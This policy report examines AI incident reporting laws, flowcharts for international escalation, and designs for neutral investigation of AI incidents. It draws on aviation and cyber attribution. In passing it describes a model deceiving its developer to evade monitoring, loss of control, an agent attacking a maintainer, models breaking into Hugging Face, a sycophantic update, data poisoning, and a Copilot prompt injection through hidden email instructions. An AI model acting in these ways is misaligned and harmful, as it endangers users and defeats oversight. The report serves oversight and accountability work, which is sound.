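A government can warn other countries only about incidents it knows of, and companies are often the first to notice an AI failure. Wei and Heim found in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) that in July 2025 only China and the EU had laws requiring companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI (models that can do many kinds of task). California and New York passed their own reporting laws later that year.

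### Who must report what

| Rule | Who tells whom | What they report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems tell national regulators | Serious incidents | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise | In force, but with limited reach so far |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models tell the European AI Office | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | In force |
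| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers tell the state's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours to an appropriate authority if death or serious injury is imminent | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers tell the state | Critical safety incidents, as in California | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | Providers tell the authorities | Illegal content | Promptly | In force |
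| China's 2025 measures on cyber incidents | Network operators tell regulators or the police | Cyber incidents above the lowest of four levels | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other operators | In force since November 2025 |

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Sidhu and colleagues point out that this definition leaves out near misses.

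*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) lists Article 73 of the EU AI Act among the binding duties in force. But the Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law amending the Act, postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, so Article 73 may not bind many companies yet. The same law lets some providers report directly to the European AI Office instead of going through a member state.

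California's law covers frontier models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. It recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk becomes real, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident
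- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

Only the last of these can require a report before anyone is harmed. An earlier version of New York's law set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but the final version adopted California's definition.

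China's rules on generative AI mostly govern what chatbots produce, but they also require providers to give users a way to report problems. The country's cybersecurity rules require faster reporting. They cover software faults as well as attacks, so they would apply to an AI failure that disrupted a network. An operator that doesn't yet know the cause can send the basic facts first. China's national emergency plan, revised in February 2025, lists AI security among the risks that officials must prepare for, but it organises the government's response and does not separately require AI developers to report.

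In the hypothetical payment crisis, the developers would probably report little under these laws. If nobody had died, California's law would require the American company to report only if the damage passed $1 billion or the model had deceived the company. A payment failure that engineers could undo might not meet the EU's test, because it could be serious without being irreversible. A Chinese bank would probably have to report within an hour, because its duty depends on the disruption, not on AI's role. The EU also has separate incident rules for financial firms. Governments would therefore probably hear first from the banks, which could describe the failed payments but might not know that an AI agent had caused them.

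### Twenty places without a frontier developer

Schwab and colleagues looked for rules on general-purpose AI in 20 jurisdictions that had no frontier developer in July 2026, including the EU, Britain, India, Japan and Brazil. Of their 105 records on serious incidents, 27 are provisions that require or recommend reporting, and the other 78 are cases where they confirmed that a rule did not exist. Ten of the 20 jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own, though EU law applies in two of them, France and Germany.

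A reporting duty is hard to enforce unless it specifies what triggers a report, who receives it, when it is due and what happens if nobody sends it. Only three of the 27 provisions include both a deadline and a consequence. Two are EU rules, and the third is a Brazilian rule that requires courts to report problems with generative AI within 72 hours. Six others contain only a promise to build a reporting system or a grant of power to build one.

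Outside the EU, Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty in force for AI model providers to report serious incidents. South Korea comes close because it has a binding law on powerful general-purpose models, but its duty to report is in guidelines for the financial sector and applies to financial companies. India has five reporting provisions, none of which applies to model providers. The United Arab Emirates has 32 provisions on assessing, testing or restricting AI, but none on reporting incidents.

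The mapping is a working paper, and counting provisions gives a line of guidance the same weight as a statute. Still, the mapping is consistent with the World Internet Conference's finding that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had relatively stable arrangements for incident reporting. In the payment crisis, the owner of the rented machines in the third country might well have no AI-specific duty to tell its own government anything.

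This also limits what an international system could collect. Wei and Heim note that the IAEA's incident reporting system for nuclear plants generally admits only countries that already have a national one. An international reporting system for AI incidents with the same condition would exclude at least eight of the 20 jurisdictions.

### What nine industries learned about reporting

Wei and Heim break the design of a reporting system down into seven choices:

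- its goal, either learning from incidents or holding companies accountable
- who submits reports and who receives them
- whether it covers safety, violations of rights or security
- how far a risk must develop before someone reports it, from a hazard to a near miss to actual harm
- whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory
- whether reporters are named, confidential or anonymous
- what the recipient does next, such as sharing the information, publishing it, auditing the company or taking regulatory action

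They then compared reporting systems in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Few systems served both learning and accountability, because people are less willing to report their mistakes to an agency that can fine them. Regulators usually ran the mandatory systems, while agencies without the power to punish were better placed to run voluntary ones.

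A voluntary system also needs companies that want to take part. American railways set up a confidential reporting system modelled on aviation's and also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be much more willing to join, because the companies compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details.

Mandatory reporting can change how companies behave, but only if the law is worded precisely. Kesari (2023), cited by Wei and Heim, found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general cut identity theft complaints by about 10%. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report thefts even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by a further 13% in states that closed this loophole. An AI law that covered only "irreversible"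 disruption could create a similar loophole.

Most of the lessons come from near misses. In a hospital study by Mansouri and colleagues (2016), 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. If AI failures followed a similar pattern, a law that required reports only of serious harm would miss nearly all of them. Voluntary reports could cover some of the rest, and Wei and Heim argue that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss.

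More reporting rules do not always produce more knowledge. At least 22 US federal agencies have together created 45 or more requirements for reporting cyber incidents, including some duplicates, which makes the results hard to combine. Firms that expect lawsuits may also deliberately keep fewer records, which would leave investigators with less to examine.

The nine cases are all American, and Wei and Heim did not weigh the benefits of reporting against its costs. They also left open whether something other than incident reporting could better serve learning and accountability.

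### Reporting whatever contradicts the developer's claims

Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a different trigger for the United States. Before releasing a frontier model to the public, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model poses no unacceptable threat. Any event that weakens a claim in the case would count as an incident.

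Suppose a developer has claimed that its model can't help someone without cyber expertise attack critical infrastructure, then finds the model helping a user attack an electricity substation. The developer would have to report this even if the power stayed on, because its claim now looks false. Ortega thinks staff could apply this test faster than the OECD's definition of a serious hazard, which would require them to judge what "could plausibly" follow. The idea comes partly from nuclear power. In 2024 an American plant reported that a secondary containment had been out of service for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown.

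Writing the case is the first of three phases. In the second, the developer notifies a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and the agency coordinates emergency containment if necessary. In the third, the agency can examine the model and the developer's documents to find the root cause. It can then require every relevant developer to fix the same weakness.

A developer could avoid reporting by claiming very little. Ortega acknowledges this and suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The proposal also covers only publicly released models, so it would miss failures during a developer's own training and testing, such as those at OpenAI in 2026. Ortega says the proposal could in principle extend to internal use, but leaves open how it would apply to open-weight models.

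Companies might also be less frank with an agency that both investigates them and orders changes. Annex 13 avoids this in aviation by keeping investigators independent of the regulator. An agency set up to protect national security would keep its own government well informed, but it would probably classify much of what it learned, so other countries might hear nothing.

### Eight tests for an international response

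*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a flowchart for deciding whether a government that knows about an incident should involve other countries. The flowchart has three possible outcomes: an escalation mobilises an international response, an alert offers information or support, and a discard means that no international response is needed.

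They started with 27 possible criteria and kept eight. They dropped intent, because responders can rarely establish it in the early hours and don't need it to decide whether to call for help. The remaining tests come in this order:

1. **AI's role.** Was an AI system a cause? If the answer is uncertain, the case stays open while someone looks into it.
2. **Scope.** Do the rules exclude the area concerned, such as military AI? Gomez and colleagues recommend excluding nothing.
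3. **Immediate triggers.** Has an AI system given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Has someone taken the weights of a dangerous model, with no confirmation that the leak is contained? Is the developer unable to confirm that it can correct the system or shut it down? A single "yes" means escalation.
4. **Pattern.** Does the incident share a cause with a recent one? If so, assessors add up the harm. They look back about 30 days for a technical cause such as the same model, 60 days for a similar use, and 90 days for similar behaviour by different models.
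5. **Severity.** Has any of ten kinds of harm reached "severe" or "catastrophic", the top two levels of a five-level scale from MIT? If so, escalate.
6. **Spread.** Is there confirmed harm in two or more countries? If so, escalate. Also escalate if harm is still spreading across borders and is irreversible or needs action abroad to contain it. Other harm that is spreading across borders leads to an alert.
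7. **Lasting damage.** Does permanent harm in one country have consequences for others? If so, escalate.
8. **Near miss.** Would the harm have been at least severe, and could the same failure affect other developers or countries? If so, send an alert. Otherwise, discard the case.

The immediate triggers work like the International Health Regulations' short list of diseases that countries must always report. The triggers apply before anyone has confirmed harm, because waiting could make the harm impossible to stop.

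### Ten incidents put to the test

Gomez and colleagues then took ten real incidents through the flowchart.

| Incident | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-espionage with Claude | Hackers linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's coding tool against critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
| Sexual deepfakes | Users of xAI's chatbot Grok made about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at the peak, including of minors | Escalate |
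| Psychological harm | About 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Escalate |
| Russian influence campaign | Military intelligence funded fake news articles and media made with AI | Escalate |
| Poisoned training data | The Pravda network of more than 280 websites planted pro-Kremlin disinformation for AI models to absorb | Escalate |
| Moltbook database | Security researchers found the accounts of AI agents exposed | Alert |
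| Hostile coding agent | An agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution | Alert |
| Alleged ricin plot in India | Police stopped a suspected attack, and nobody confirmed that AI had played a part | Discard |
| Military targeting in Gaza | Israel's army reportedly used AI systems to identify targets | Discard |
| School shooting in Canada | OpenAI allegedly did not alert the authorities after flagging the attacker's violent chats | Discard |

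The Moltbook case shows how the tests work together. In January 2026, researchers from the security firm Wiz got into a database belonging to Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in less than three minutes. They could see about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, the keys that let software into an account. Some of the agents had permission to handle money. The researchers disclosed the weakness, and the exposure ended within hours.

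The exposure put AI agents' accounts at risk, so the case meets the test of AI's role, though one could argue that the real fault was an unprotected database. The case isn't military, and nobody had stolen a model's weights or lost control of a system. If there is no related incident in the relevant period, assessors judge it alone. Gomez and colleagues put the actual harm at level 2 or 3, too low to escalate the case on severity. The exposure was no longer spreading, and there was no clear lasting damage to other countries. But a malicious intruder could have caused harm at level 4 or 5, and other platforms might have the same weakness, so the case qualifies for an alert under the near-miss test.

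Another assessor could easily have reached a different result on the test of spread, which escalates any confirmed harm in two or more countries, however slight. The 35,000 email addresses probably belonged to people in several countries, but Gomez and colleagues presumably did not count their exposure as confirmed harm abroad. Read literally, the test would also call for an international response if a chatbot gave a few customers in France and Belgium the wrong refund.

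One trigger for immediate escalation is that the developer can't confirm that it can shut the system down. The payment crisis would meet this test, because the Chinese developer has no control over the altered model on the rented machines. Escalation seems right in that case, but any open-weight model running on someone else's computer would also meet the test. China's best models are mostly open-weight, and Beijing could object that the rule made nearly every incident involving them international. In their summary, Gomez and colleagues describe the trigger more narrowly, as a system that has "evaded the control" of its developer, which would partly avoid the problem.

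The treatment of military AI is inconsistent. The framework recommends no exclusions, but Gomez and colleagues discarded the targeting case because it was military, even though they estimated its severity at 5, the highest in the set. They suggest that such cases might at least go to another body or be recorded.

### How serious incidents go unreported

Gomez and colleagues used the ten cases and variations on them to look for weaknesses in existing laws. They found four features that could make a law miss serious incidents.

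The most dangerous trigger is one that waits for confirmed harm. If someone steals the weights of a frontier model from a developer in California, the theft alone is not a critical safety incident under the state's clause on stolen weights, which also requires a death or injury. The developer may learn of the theft within hours, but any injury could happen months later in another country, where the developer wouldn't see it. Investigators there may not know that the attacker used a stolen model. Neither would then have both facts the law requires for a report, and the thief could have made many copies of the weights by the time anyone connects the injury to the theft.

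The same can happen when a model gives useful advice on making a biological weapon. Gomez and colleagues intend the immediate triggers to make a few such events legally reportable in themselves. This would produce some false alarms, and they acknowledge that unnecessary escalation could reduce confidence in the process. Somani and colleagues found that companies' own safety frameworks also lack clear thresholds for escalating incidents in which people lose control of an AI system.

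A second weakness is judging every incident separately. A single deepfake is unlikely to concern several governments, but thousands an hour may. California's definition of a catastrophic risk refers to damage from "a single incident", so it does not cover the combined damage from many smaller ones. EU rules already require financial firms to assess related computer failures over six months together. An AI company could spot repeated failures of its own model, but only a central body with data from several companies could reliably detect the same behaviour in different models.

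Some thresholds are also too hard to apply quickly. Under the EU AI Act, a company may have to decide whether an event infringed obligations that protect fundamental rights, which lawyers could dispute for months. Gomez and colleagues suggest agreeing on measurable signs in advance and testing them on real cases.

The fourth weakness is that laws are written for events with a beginning, while some harms are more like a continuing condition. The 500,000 ChatGPT users a week, for example, did not become an incident on a particular day. A regulator could instead set a normal level and require a report when the figure rises well above it or stays high. That would require continuous data, and companies have so far published only occasional snapshots. If each company chose its own normal level, a high one would also make its figures look unremarkable.

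Better reporting laws for developers would still miss some incidents. The Russian influence campaign left no signal in any developer's systems, according to Gomez and colleagues, and only intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors detected it. A government that relied on company reports would not have known there was anything to escalate.

The stress test is fairly weak evidence that the flowchart works. The people who wrote the rules also chose the ten incidents and decided the outcomes, with no independent set of right answers to check them against. The two Russian cases share an entry in the AI Incident Database, so they are not fully separate tests. Gomez and colleagues accept that other assessors might judge the cases differently and recommend exercises with a wider group. A more demanding test would give the same files to officials in two rival countries, without letting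 them confer, and compare which incidents each side escalated.

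## Designs for joint and neutral investigation of AI incidents, 2021 to 2026

Two rival governments that agreed an incident was serious would still need to find out what had happened. A neutral investigator, a body that belongs to none of the parties in dispute, could do this, but nobody has created one for AI. The most detailed plans come from cybersecurity, where three groups designed organisations between 2014 and 2017 to establish who was behind major cyberattacks. Companies held much of the evidence, and governments often made accusations without publishing theirs, problems that an AI investigator would also face.

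### Three plans for investigating cyberattacks

*Confidence-Building Measures in Cyberspace* (Healey, Mallery and colleagues, 2014), a report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, recommended modest steps that rivals could take to reduce mistrust and miscalculation. One idea was a multilateral council that would agree on which state was behind an illegal cyber campaign and then settle the dispute through a formal process. The council might also have had a role in enforcement, according to *Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017), a RAND study that compared such proposals.

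Microsoft's *From Articulation to Implementation* (Charney, English and colleagues, 2016) proposed an organisation that would investigate only significant cyberattacks, such as those on critical infrastructure. Experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society would examine the attackers' methods and the technical traces they had left. Other specialists would review the analysis, but the plan had no court-like process. The organisation would publish some of its findings under criteria agreed in advance. It was modelled on the IAEA, whose board usually decides by consensus.

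Charney and colleagues wanted the organisation to include people from at least the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, so that governments would accept its work. But those five include the United States, China and Russia, which are among the states most likely to be accused. If the organisation also decided by consensus, an accused state could stall a finding by disagreeing with it.

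Microsoft then paid RAND to study the idea. Davis and colleagues agreed that such an organisation would be useful but wanted to keep governments out of it, for three reasons. Governments often refuse to publish the intelligence behind an accusation, so outsiders can't judge it. They also make accusations for political purposes and would try to shape the findings. Finally, they would steer the organisation away from cases that might expose their own hacking.

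RAND's alternative was a Global Cyber Attribution Consortium of 20 to 40 experts from technology companies, universities and research organisations. Possible members included the American firms Microsoft and CrowdStrike, Russia's Kaspersky, and China's Huawei and ZTE. The consortium would not need a treaty, so it could start before rival powers agreed. Internet Governance Project (2017) compared this to how the internet's governing organisations stay independent of states.

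An investigation would go as follows:

1. The victim asks for one. Nobody else can.
2. The members decide whether to accept the case. RAND's model is the US Supreme Court, which hears about 80 of the 7,000 to 8,000 petitions it receives each year and needs only four of its nine justices to accept one.
3. The victim opens its networks and logs to the investigators, under confidentiality agreements. Others, including governments, may volunteer evidence.
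4. A small team, often of fewer than ten people, examines the evidence. Members work separately at first and give less weight to traces that an attacker could easily fake.
5. The members try to reach a consensus. If they fail, they record majority and minority opinions. They also state how confident they are.
6. The parties concerned see the main findings and have a fixed period to respond before the consortium publishes them.

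The chance to respond resembles the opportunity that Annex 13 gives states to comment on a draft accident report. The rule that only a victim can start an investigation is a weakness, though, because a wrongly accused government could not ask the consortium to clear it. In aviation, an accident leads to an investigation whether or not anyone asks for one.

### Why nobody built them

Intelligence agencies were unlikely to help any of these organisations. A government that has learned of an attack by spying on the attacker may lose its source if it publishes the proof. Davis and colleagues accepted that this would sometimes prevent the consortium from reaching a finding, and suggested that it should then declare that it needed government intelligence.

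They also pointed out that private investigators had solved important cases without such help. In 2013 the American security firm Mandiant linked data thefts from at least 141 victims to a unit of the Chinese army. It published its evidence, including more than 3,000 technical indicators, which other specialists could use to test the accusation. China's foreign ministry called the report "groundless criticism", and the head of another security firm argued that Mandiant had not properly ruled out other culprits or the possibility of planted clues.

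Private firms may not be neutral either. The CIA's investment fund had helped finance FireEye, the firm that later bought Mandiant, and critics had accused Kaspersky of ignoring suspected Russian attacks. RAND proposed having so many different members that no government could control the result through one of them. This might work for a panel of 40, but a team of ten would have to include people from both sides of a dispute.

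Findings might also change little without enforcement. Davis and colleagues conceded that some attackers do not mind being exposed, but they wanted the consortium to have a narrow task and leave any punishment to governments. They cited the international inquiries into the sinking of the South Korean warship *Cheonan* in 2010 and the downing of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, which a University of Washington team (2017) also examined. North Korea and Russia denied responsibility, but in RAND's view the international teams and the published technical details convinced most others. An investigation can therefore be worth having even if the accused state rejects its findings, because other governments have to decide whom to believe.

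None of the three proposals led to the organisation it described. One likely obstacle, probably among several, is that both governments and companies value being able to stay silent. Charney and colleagues explained that a government might not reveal that it has identified an attacker because it may want to keep watching the intruder, protect its method of detection or avoid upsetting negotiations on something else. According to the research institute ORF America, states increasingly work on attribution with private security firms, which carry out the technical forensics. A company may find that the attacking state is also a customer. RAND's consortium would have relied on such companies for its members, and its designers discussed funding only briefly.

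Washington and Beijing also disagree about public accusations themselves. A joint study by the Carnegie Endowment and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies describes this disagreement as increasingly harmful to relations. Davis and colleagues note that Chinese officials have suggested that attribution is nearly impossible. A government that takes this view has little reason to join an organisation whose only job is attribution.

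An AI investigator could first establish what the system did and how to stop it. A separate inquiry could take up the more threatening question of whether a state had ordered the system's actions, as aviation separates the causes of an accident from legal guilt. Davis and colleagues observed that Security Council members can assess evidence against terrorists together because terrorists are a shared problem. An AI agent that had escaped everyone's control might be a shared problem too, and the players in RAND's 2025 crisis exercise wanted China's help once they believed they faced such an agent.

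### Five designs for AI

CNAS (2021) proposed the earliest of the AI designs, an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement for military systems that can act without a human directing each move. If an uncrewed ship fires on a foreign vessel, the foreign government may not know whether a commander ordered the attack or the software failed. The agreement would set rules for how such systems behave near foreign forces, especially at sea and in the air. Governments would share information about deployments in disputed areas, and their militaries would consult each other about incidents, possibly over a hotline.

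The model was the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed to stop dangerous manoeuvres between their navies. CNAS pointed out that a foreign navy does not need to read a drone's code to see whether the drone follows the rules. That advantage would mostly disappear in the hypothetical payment crisis, because a foreign government cannot observe from outside what an agent does in a bank's software.

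The agreement would let a government ask what had happened, but not check the answer. CNAS presented it as an idea for study, and acknowledged that incidents between American and Chinese forces had continued despite 1998 and 2014 agreements to avoid them. Founders Pledge, the charity that published *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, later gave CNAS $100,000 to study whether the agreement was feasible, and CNAS (2024) published a further report on uncrewed systems in the Indo-Pacific. Russia Matters' *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* argues that the time is right because the future of military AI is still uncertain and can be influenced. But according to War on the Rocks, scenario exercises suggest that such measures may not work in a full-blown crisis. If so, they would help most with the small encounters that might lead to one.

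The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior civilian scientists from China and Western countries, including Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. Their statement from a September 2024 meeting in Venice urged governments to make emergency-preparedness agreements. National AI safety authorities would register advanced models, report incidents, and agree on contingency plans and "tripwires", the warning signs that should lead to action.

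A tripwire could bring governments together before anyone was hurt, as could the immediate triggers that Gomez and colleagues later proposed for the same purpose. But the scientists did not design a way to investigate incidents. A Chinese authority that learned of an incident with an American model would know whom to contact but would have no agreed way to examine the model.

In December 2025 the Athens Roundtable, an annual conference on AI and law, met in London and held a closed session on serious incidents. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* reports that 36 experts from 12 countries took part, including people from the OECD, safety institutes and frontier AI companies. The recommendations had notable support in the discussions but not consensus.

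The participants disagreed about basic terms. Some definitions of an incident require proven harm, while others include near misses. Some cover only malfunctions, while others also cover deliberate misuse of a system that worked as intended. An international investigator would need governments to agree on a definition first, because an accused government could otherwise argue that no "incident" had taken place.

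Participants in the session also noted that after an incident, investigators often can't tell which AI system was involved, how it had been modified, or where else it was running. Contracts often stop a model's developer and the firm that deployed it from seeing each other's data. The Future Society recommends that governments set minimum duties for every company in the supply chain. It also suggests considering strict liability, under which a company can owe damages even if nobody proves it was careless.

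Strict liability could help victims, and it would make it less important who was negligent. But it could also make companies more guarded with investigators, because evidence that their system caused the harm might be enough to make them liable.

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), the Chatham House paper that recommends "off-the-shelf" treaties, focuses on how governments should prepare for a crisis. It proposes giving safety institutes a formal role in the response, with trigger conditions set in advance. It also calls for procedures for shutting down models, private channels between rival governments, and better ways for companies to share information with the state. Officials would prepare public explanations that avoid panic and "misattribution".

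These preparations would help allied governments act together. They are less suited to an inquiry that includes the accused, partly because a safety institute that had just helped its government manage the crisis would struggle to investigate neutrally afterwards. Wilkinson and colleagues are also pessimistic about access, arguing that China can't accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes, and that the United States has no incentive to restrain its AI industry through international agreements.

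OpenAI's idea was more ambitious and much less detailed. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reported in May that Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, supported a body led by the United States with China as a member. The body could resemble the IAEA and grow out of links between CAISI and safety institutes in other countries. Lehane made the proposal hours before President Trump began a summit with President Xi Jinping in Beijing. It was unclear whether the White House would agree, since its officials had rejected global governance of AI.

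The IAEA is a weaker model for investigating incidents than for setting standards. Its inspectors normally visit nuclear sites that a state has declared, so they know whose site they are inspecting, whereas after an AI incident it may be unclear whose system was involved. Beijing would also find it hard to accept American leadership when an incident involved an American company.

In July OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for a US-led forum to provide "expert and impartial analysis of capabilities and risks", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). On 15 July *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) described American rules as the groundwork for a US-led framework and part of "a democratic vision for AI", wording unlikely to appeal to the Chinese government. On 21 July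 OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, an incident that could have been one of the first cases for the forum Altman had proposed.

The table compares the five AI designs with RAND's consortium.

| Design | What starts it | Members | Evidence and custody | Publication | Does it assign blame? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's cyber consortium (2017) | A victim's request, if the members accept it | 20 to 40 experts from outside government | The victim opens its networks; confidentiality agreements protect unrelated data | All findings | Yes, with a stated level of confidence |
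| Autonomous Incidents Agreement (2021) | An encounter or a deployment in a disputed area | States, through their militaries | Visible behaviour and what the other side discloses; each military keeps its own records | Private consultation | No |
| Venice agreements (2024) | Tripwires and incident reports | National AI safety authorities | Model registration and disclosure; custody not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
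| Athens Roundtable proposals (2025) | Mandatory reports of severe incidents; voluntary reports of near misses | Governments and international bodies | Companies report to regulators and monitor their systems after release | Incident records shared across countries | Yes, through legal liability |
| Chatham House crisis protocols (2026) | Conditions and "red lines" set in advance | Governments, safety institutes and companies | Companies share their data with governments through trusted channels | Prepared public explanations | Yes, through joint attribution |
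| OpenAI's US-led body (2026) | Not specified | The United States as leader, with China and others | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

RAND's consortium has the most complete procedure, but its way of getting evidence would work badly for AI incidents. Much of the evidence of a cyberattack is on the victim's network, so investigators can get it with the victim's permission. In the payment crisis, the banks could show investigators the failed transfers and the agent's activity in the banks' software. But the agent's instructions would be in the American company's records and perhaps on the rented machines in the third country, and the banks would have no right to open either.

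### What an investigator would need to see

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* sets out the evidence needed to investigate three kinds of cause. The system may have a flaw from its training or design. Something in its surroundings may have triggered the failure, such as a web page with hidden instructions or access to more tools than the task required. The agent may also have made an error while working, such as overlooking a warning or misreading a request. These causes often combine, so an investigator needs evidence about all three.

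The evidence falls into three groups:

- **Activity logs** record everything that went into and came out of each part of the system. They include the developer's standing instructions, the user's requests, the material that the agent read, its written reasoning and its actions, all with times and identifiers.
- **System documentation and access** cover the exact version of the model, how the developer trained it and what had changed recently. Investigators may also need to run that version themselves, with the same settings and the same surrounding software.
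- **Tool information** shows which programs and accounts the agent could use, who gave it access, what it tried to do with them, and what state they were in before and after.

A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, shows why investigators need more than public accounts. In 2025 researchers found that an attacker could make the assistant reveal confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions, without the user doing anything. They told Microsoft, which fixed the flaw. The public notices explained what could happen but not why the assistant followed the instructions. It might have misidentified the hidden text as a request from its user, or correctly identified it as coming from a stranger and followed it anyway. These causes would call for different repairs, and an investigator would need the logs, the assistant's written reasoning and the details of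 Microsoft's defences to determine which was responsible.

Investigators with full access may still not find a clear cause. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company had every record it wanted, but could only suggest that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, might have caused the problem together. An agent's written reasoning can also mislead, because it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer. Investigators should treat it more like testimony than a flight recorder's readings, and check it against what the agent did.

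Much of this evidence doesn't last long. When the framework came out in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let some approved customers choose to have nothing stored. Britain and Russia took more than 30 days to sign the terms of the Dogger Bank inquiry, so a log with a 30-day limit would already have been deleted.

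*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* proposes that companies keep complete logs for an initial period and extend that period when someone needs to investigate. They would keep logs longer where the risks are higher, such as when an agent makes financial decisions. Incident reports would normally contain edited logs without personal details, and investigators could ask for the full versions. For an international inquiry, governments would also need to agree on who could order a company to stop deleting records. That order would have to go out on the first day, before anyone knew which country's company was at fault.

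After the payment crisis, the quality of the evidence would vary greatly from party to party. The American company would probably have the requests its model received and the answers it gave. The Chinese developer could provide only the original open-weight model and an explanation of how it was trained. The owner of the rented machines might have only billing details and network records, unless the altered model was still on the disks. The banks would have good records of the damage. An investigator would have to match these records by time, and a clock a few minutes wrong could make an effect appear to come before its cause.

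A log is also weak evidence if the organisation that kept it is a suspect. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI systems in use. Major companies already had the basic technology for 15 of them in commercial use, but Ansari judged none of the 20 adequate against a highly capable state that was running the AI system itself. Such a state could lie about which model it was running or defeat the software meant to prove it. These are one researcher's ratings, and a second person checked only seven of them, but a state that had launched an attack could clearly supply logs that made it look innocent. Logs could still help explain an accident if the company involved cooperated.

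### Where the comparison with aviation fails

Many proposals for AI borrow from aviation, and part of the comparison works well. Airliners of the same type share a design, just as copies of an AI model share weights, so a lesson from one failure can protect many other users. The framework for AI agents also borrows the idea of a chain of causes from fields such as aviation, where investigators look beyond a pilot's mistake to the training, supervision and management behind it.

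The largest gap is that AI developers have no agreed equivalent of the flight recorder. Investigators know before a crash that an airliner carries one, roughly what it stores and how to read it. AI developers decide for themselves what to log, in what format and for how long. An international standard could set the format, but it would not solve the problem of where to put the recorder. An agent that uses one company's model, another's software and a third's servers has no single place where a device could capture everything.

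An AI system also may not repeat what it did when investigators run it again. Most models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce different actions. The developer may have updated the model since the incident, and the web pages and programs that the agent used may have changed. Investigators can reduce these differences if they have the exact version of the model, its settings and, where the system used one, the "random seed", a number that lets them reproduce the random choices. Even then, an agent that spent three days interacting with other systems would be very hard to replay, because those systems would also have to behave exactly as they did.

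AI investigators have an advantage over air crash investigators because they can rerun an incident many times. A laboratory can run the model a thousand times in an isolated copy of the original setting, then remove one element, such as a suspicious email, and repeat the test. If the agent misbehaves in 300 runs with the email and in two without it, the email very probably contributed to the misbehavior.

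Trade secrets make evidence harder to get after an AI incident than after a plane crash. Aircraft makers have secrets too, but the country that leads a crash investigation holds the wreckage and the recorders. With AI, the developer usually has the evidence and investigators have to ask for it. A model's weights are especially sensitive, because anyone who copies them has the product. Some Americans have called for a US federal investigator, which could perhaps compel an American company to cooperate but would have no such power over a company in China.

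Investigators could sometimes examine a model without taking its weights away. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* suggests that they could work at the developer's premises or run tests through a specially built connection. Experts from both governments could agree on the tests, watch the results together and leave with only the findings. This would protect the company's secrets better than sending copies of the weights abroad, but the experts would still have to confirm that the model they tested was the one involved in the incident.

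A neutral body could help with this without seeing any secrets. Developers could regularly send it a cryptographic fingerprint of their logs and of each model version. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file. It does not reveal the file's contents, but even a small change to the file produces a different code. After an incident, investigators could check that the records they received matched those that existed at the time. ICAO had to check the Korean Air Lines tapes for tampering, and fingerprints would make such a check almost immediate. They would not detect a record that the developer or its government had falsified before calculating the code.

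## How two AI incidents of July 2026 were investigated

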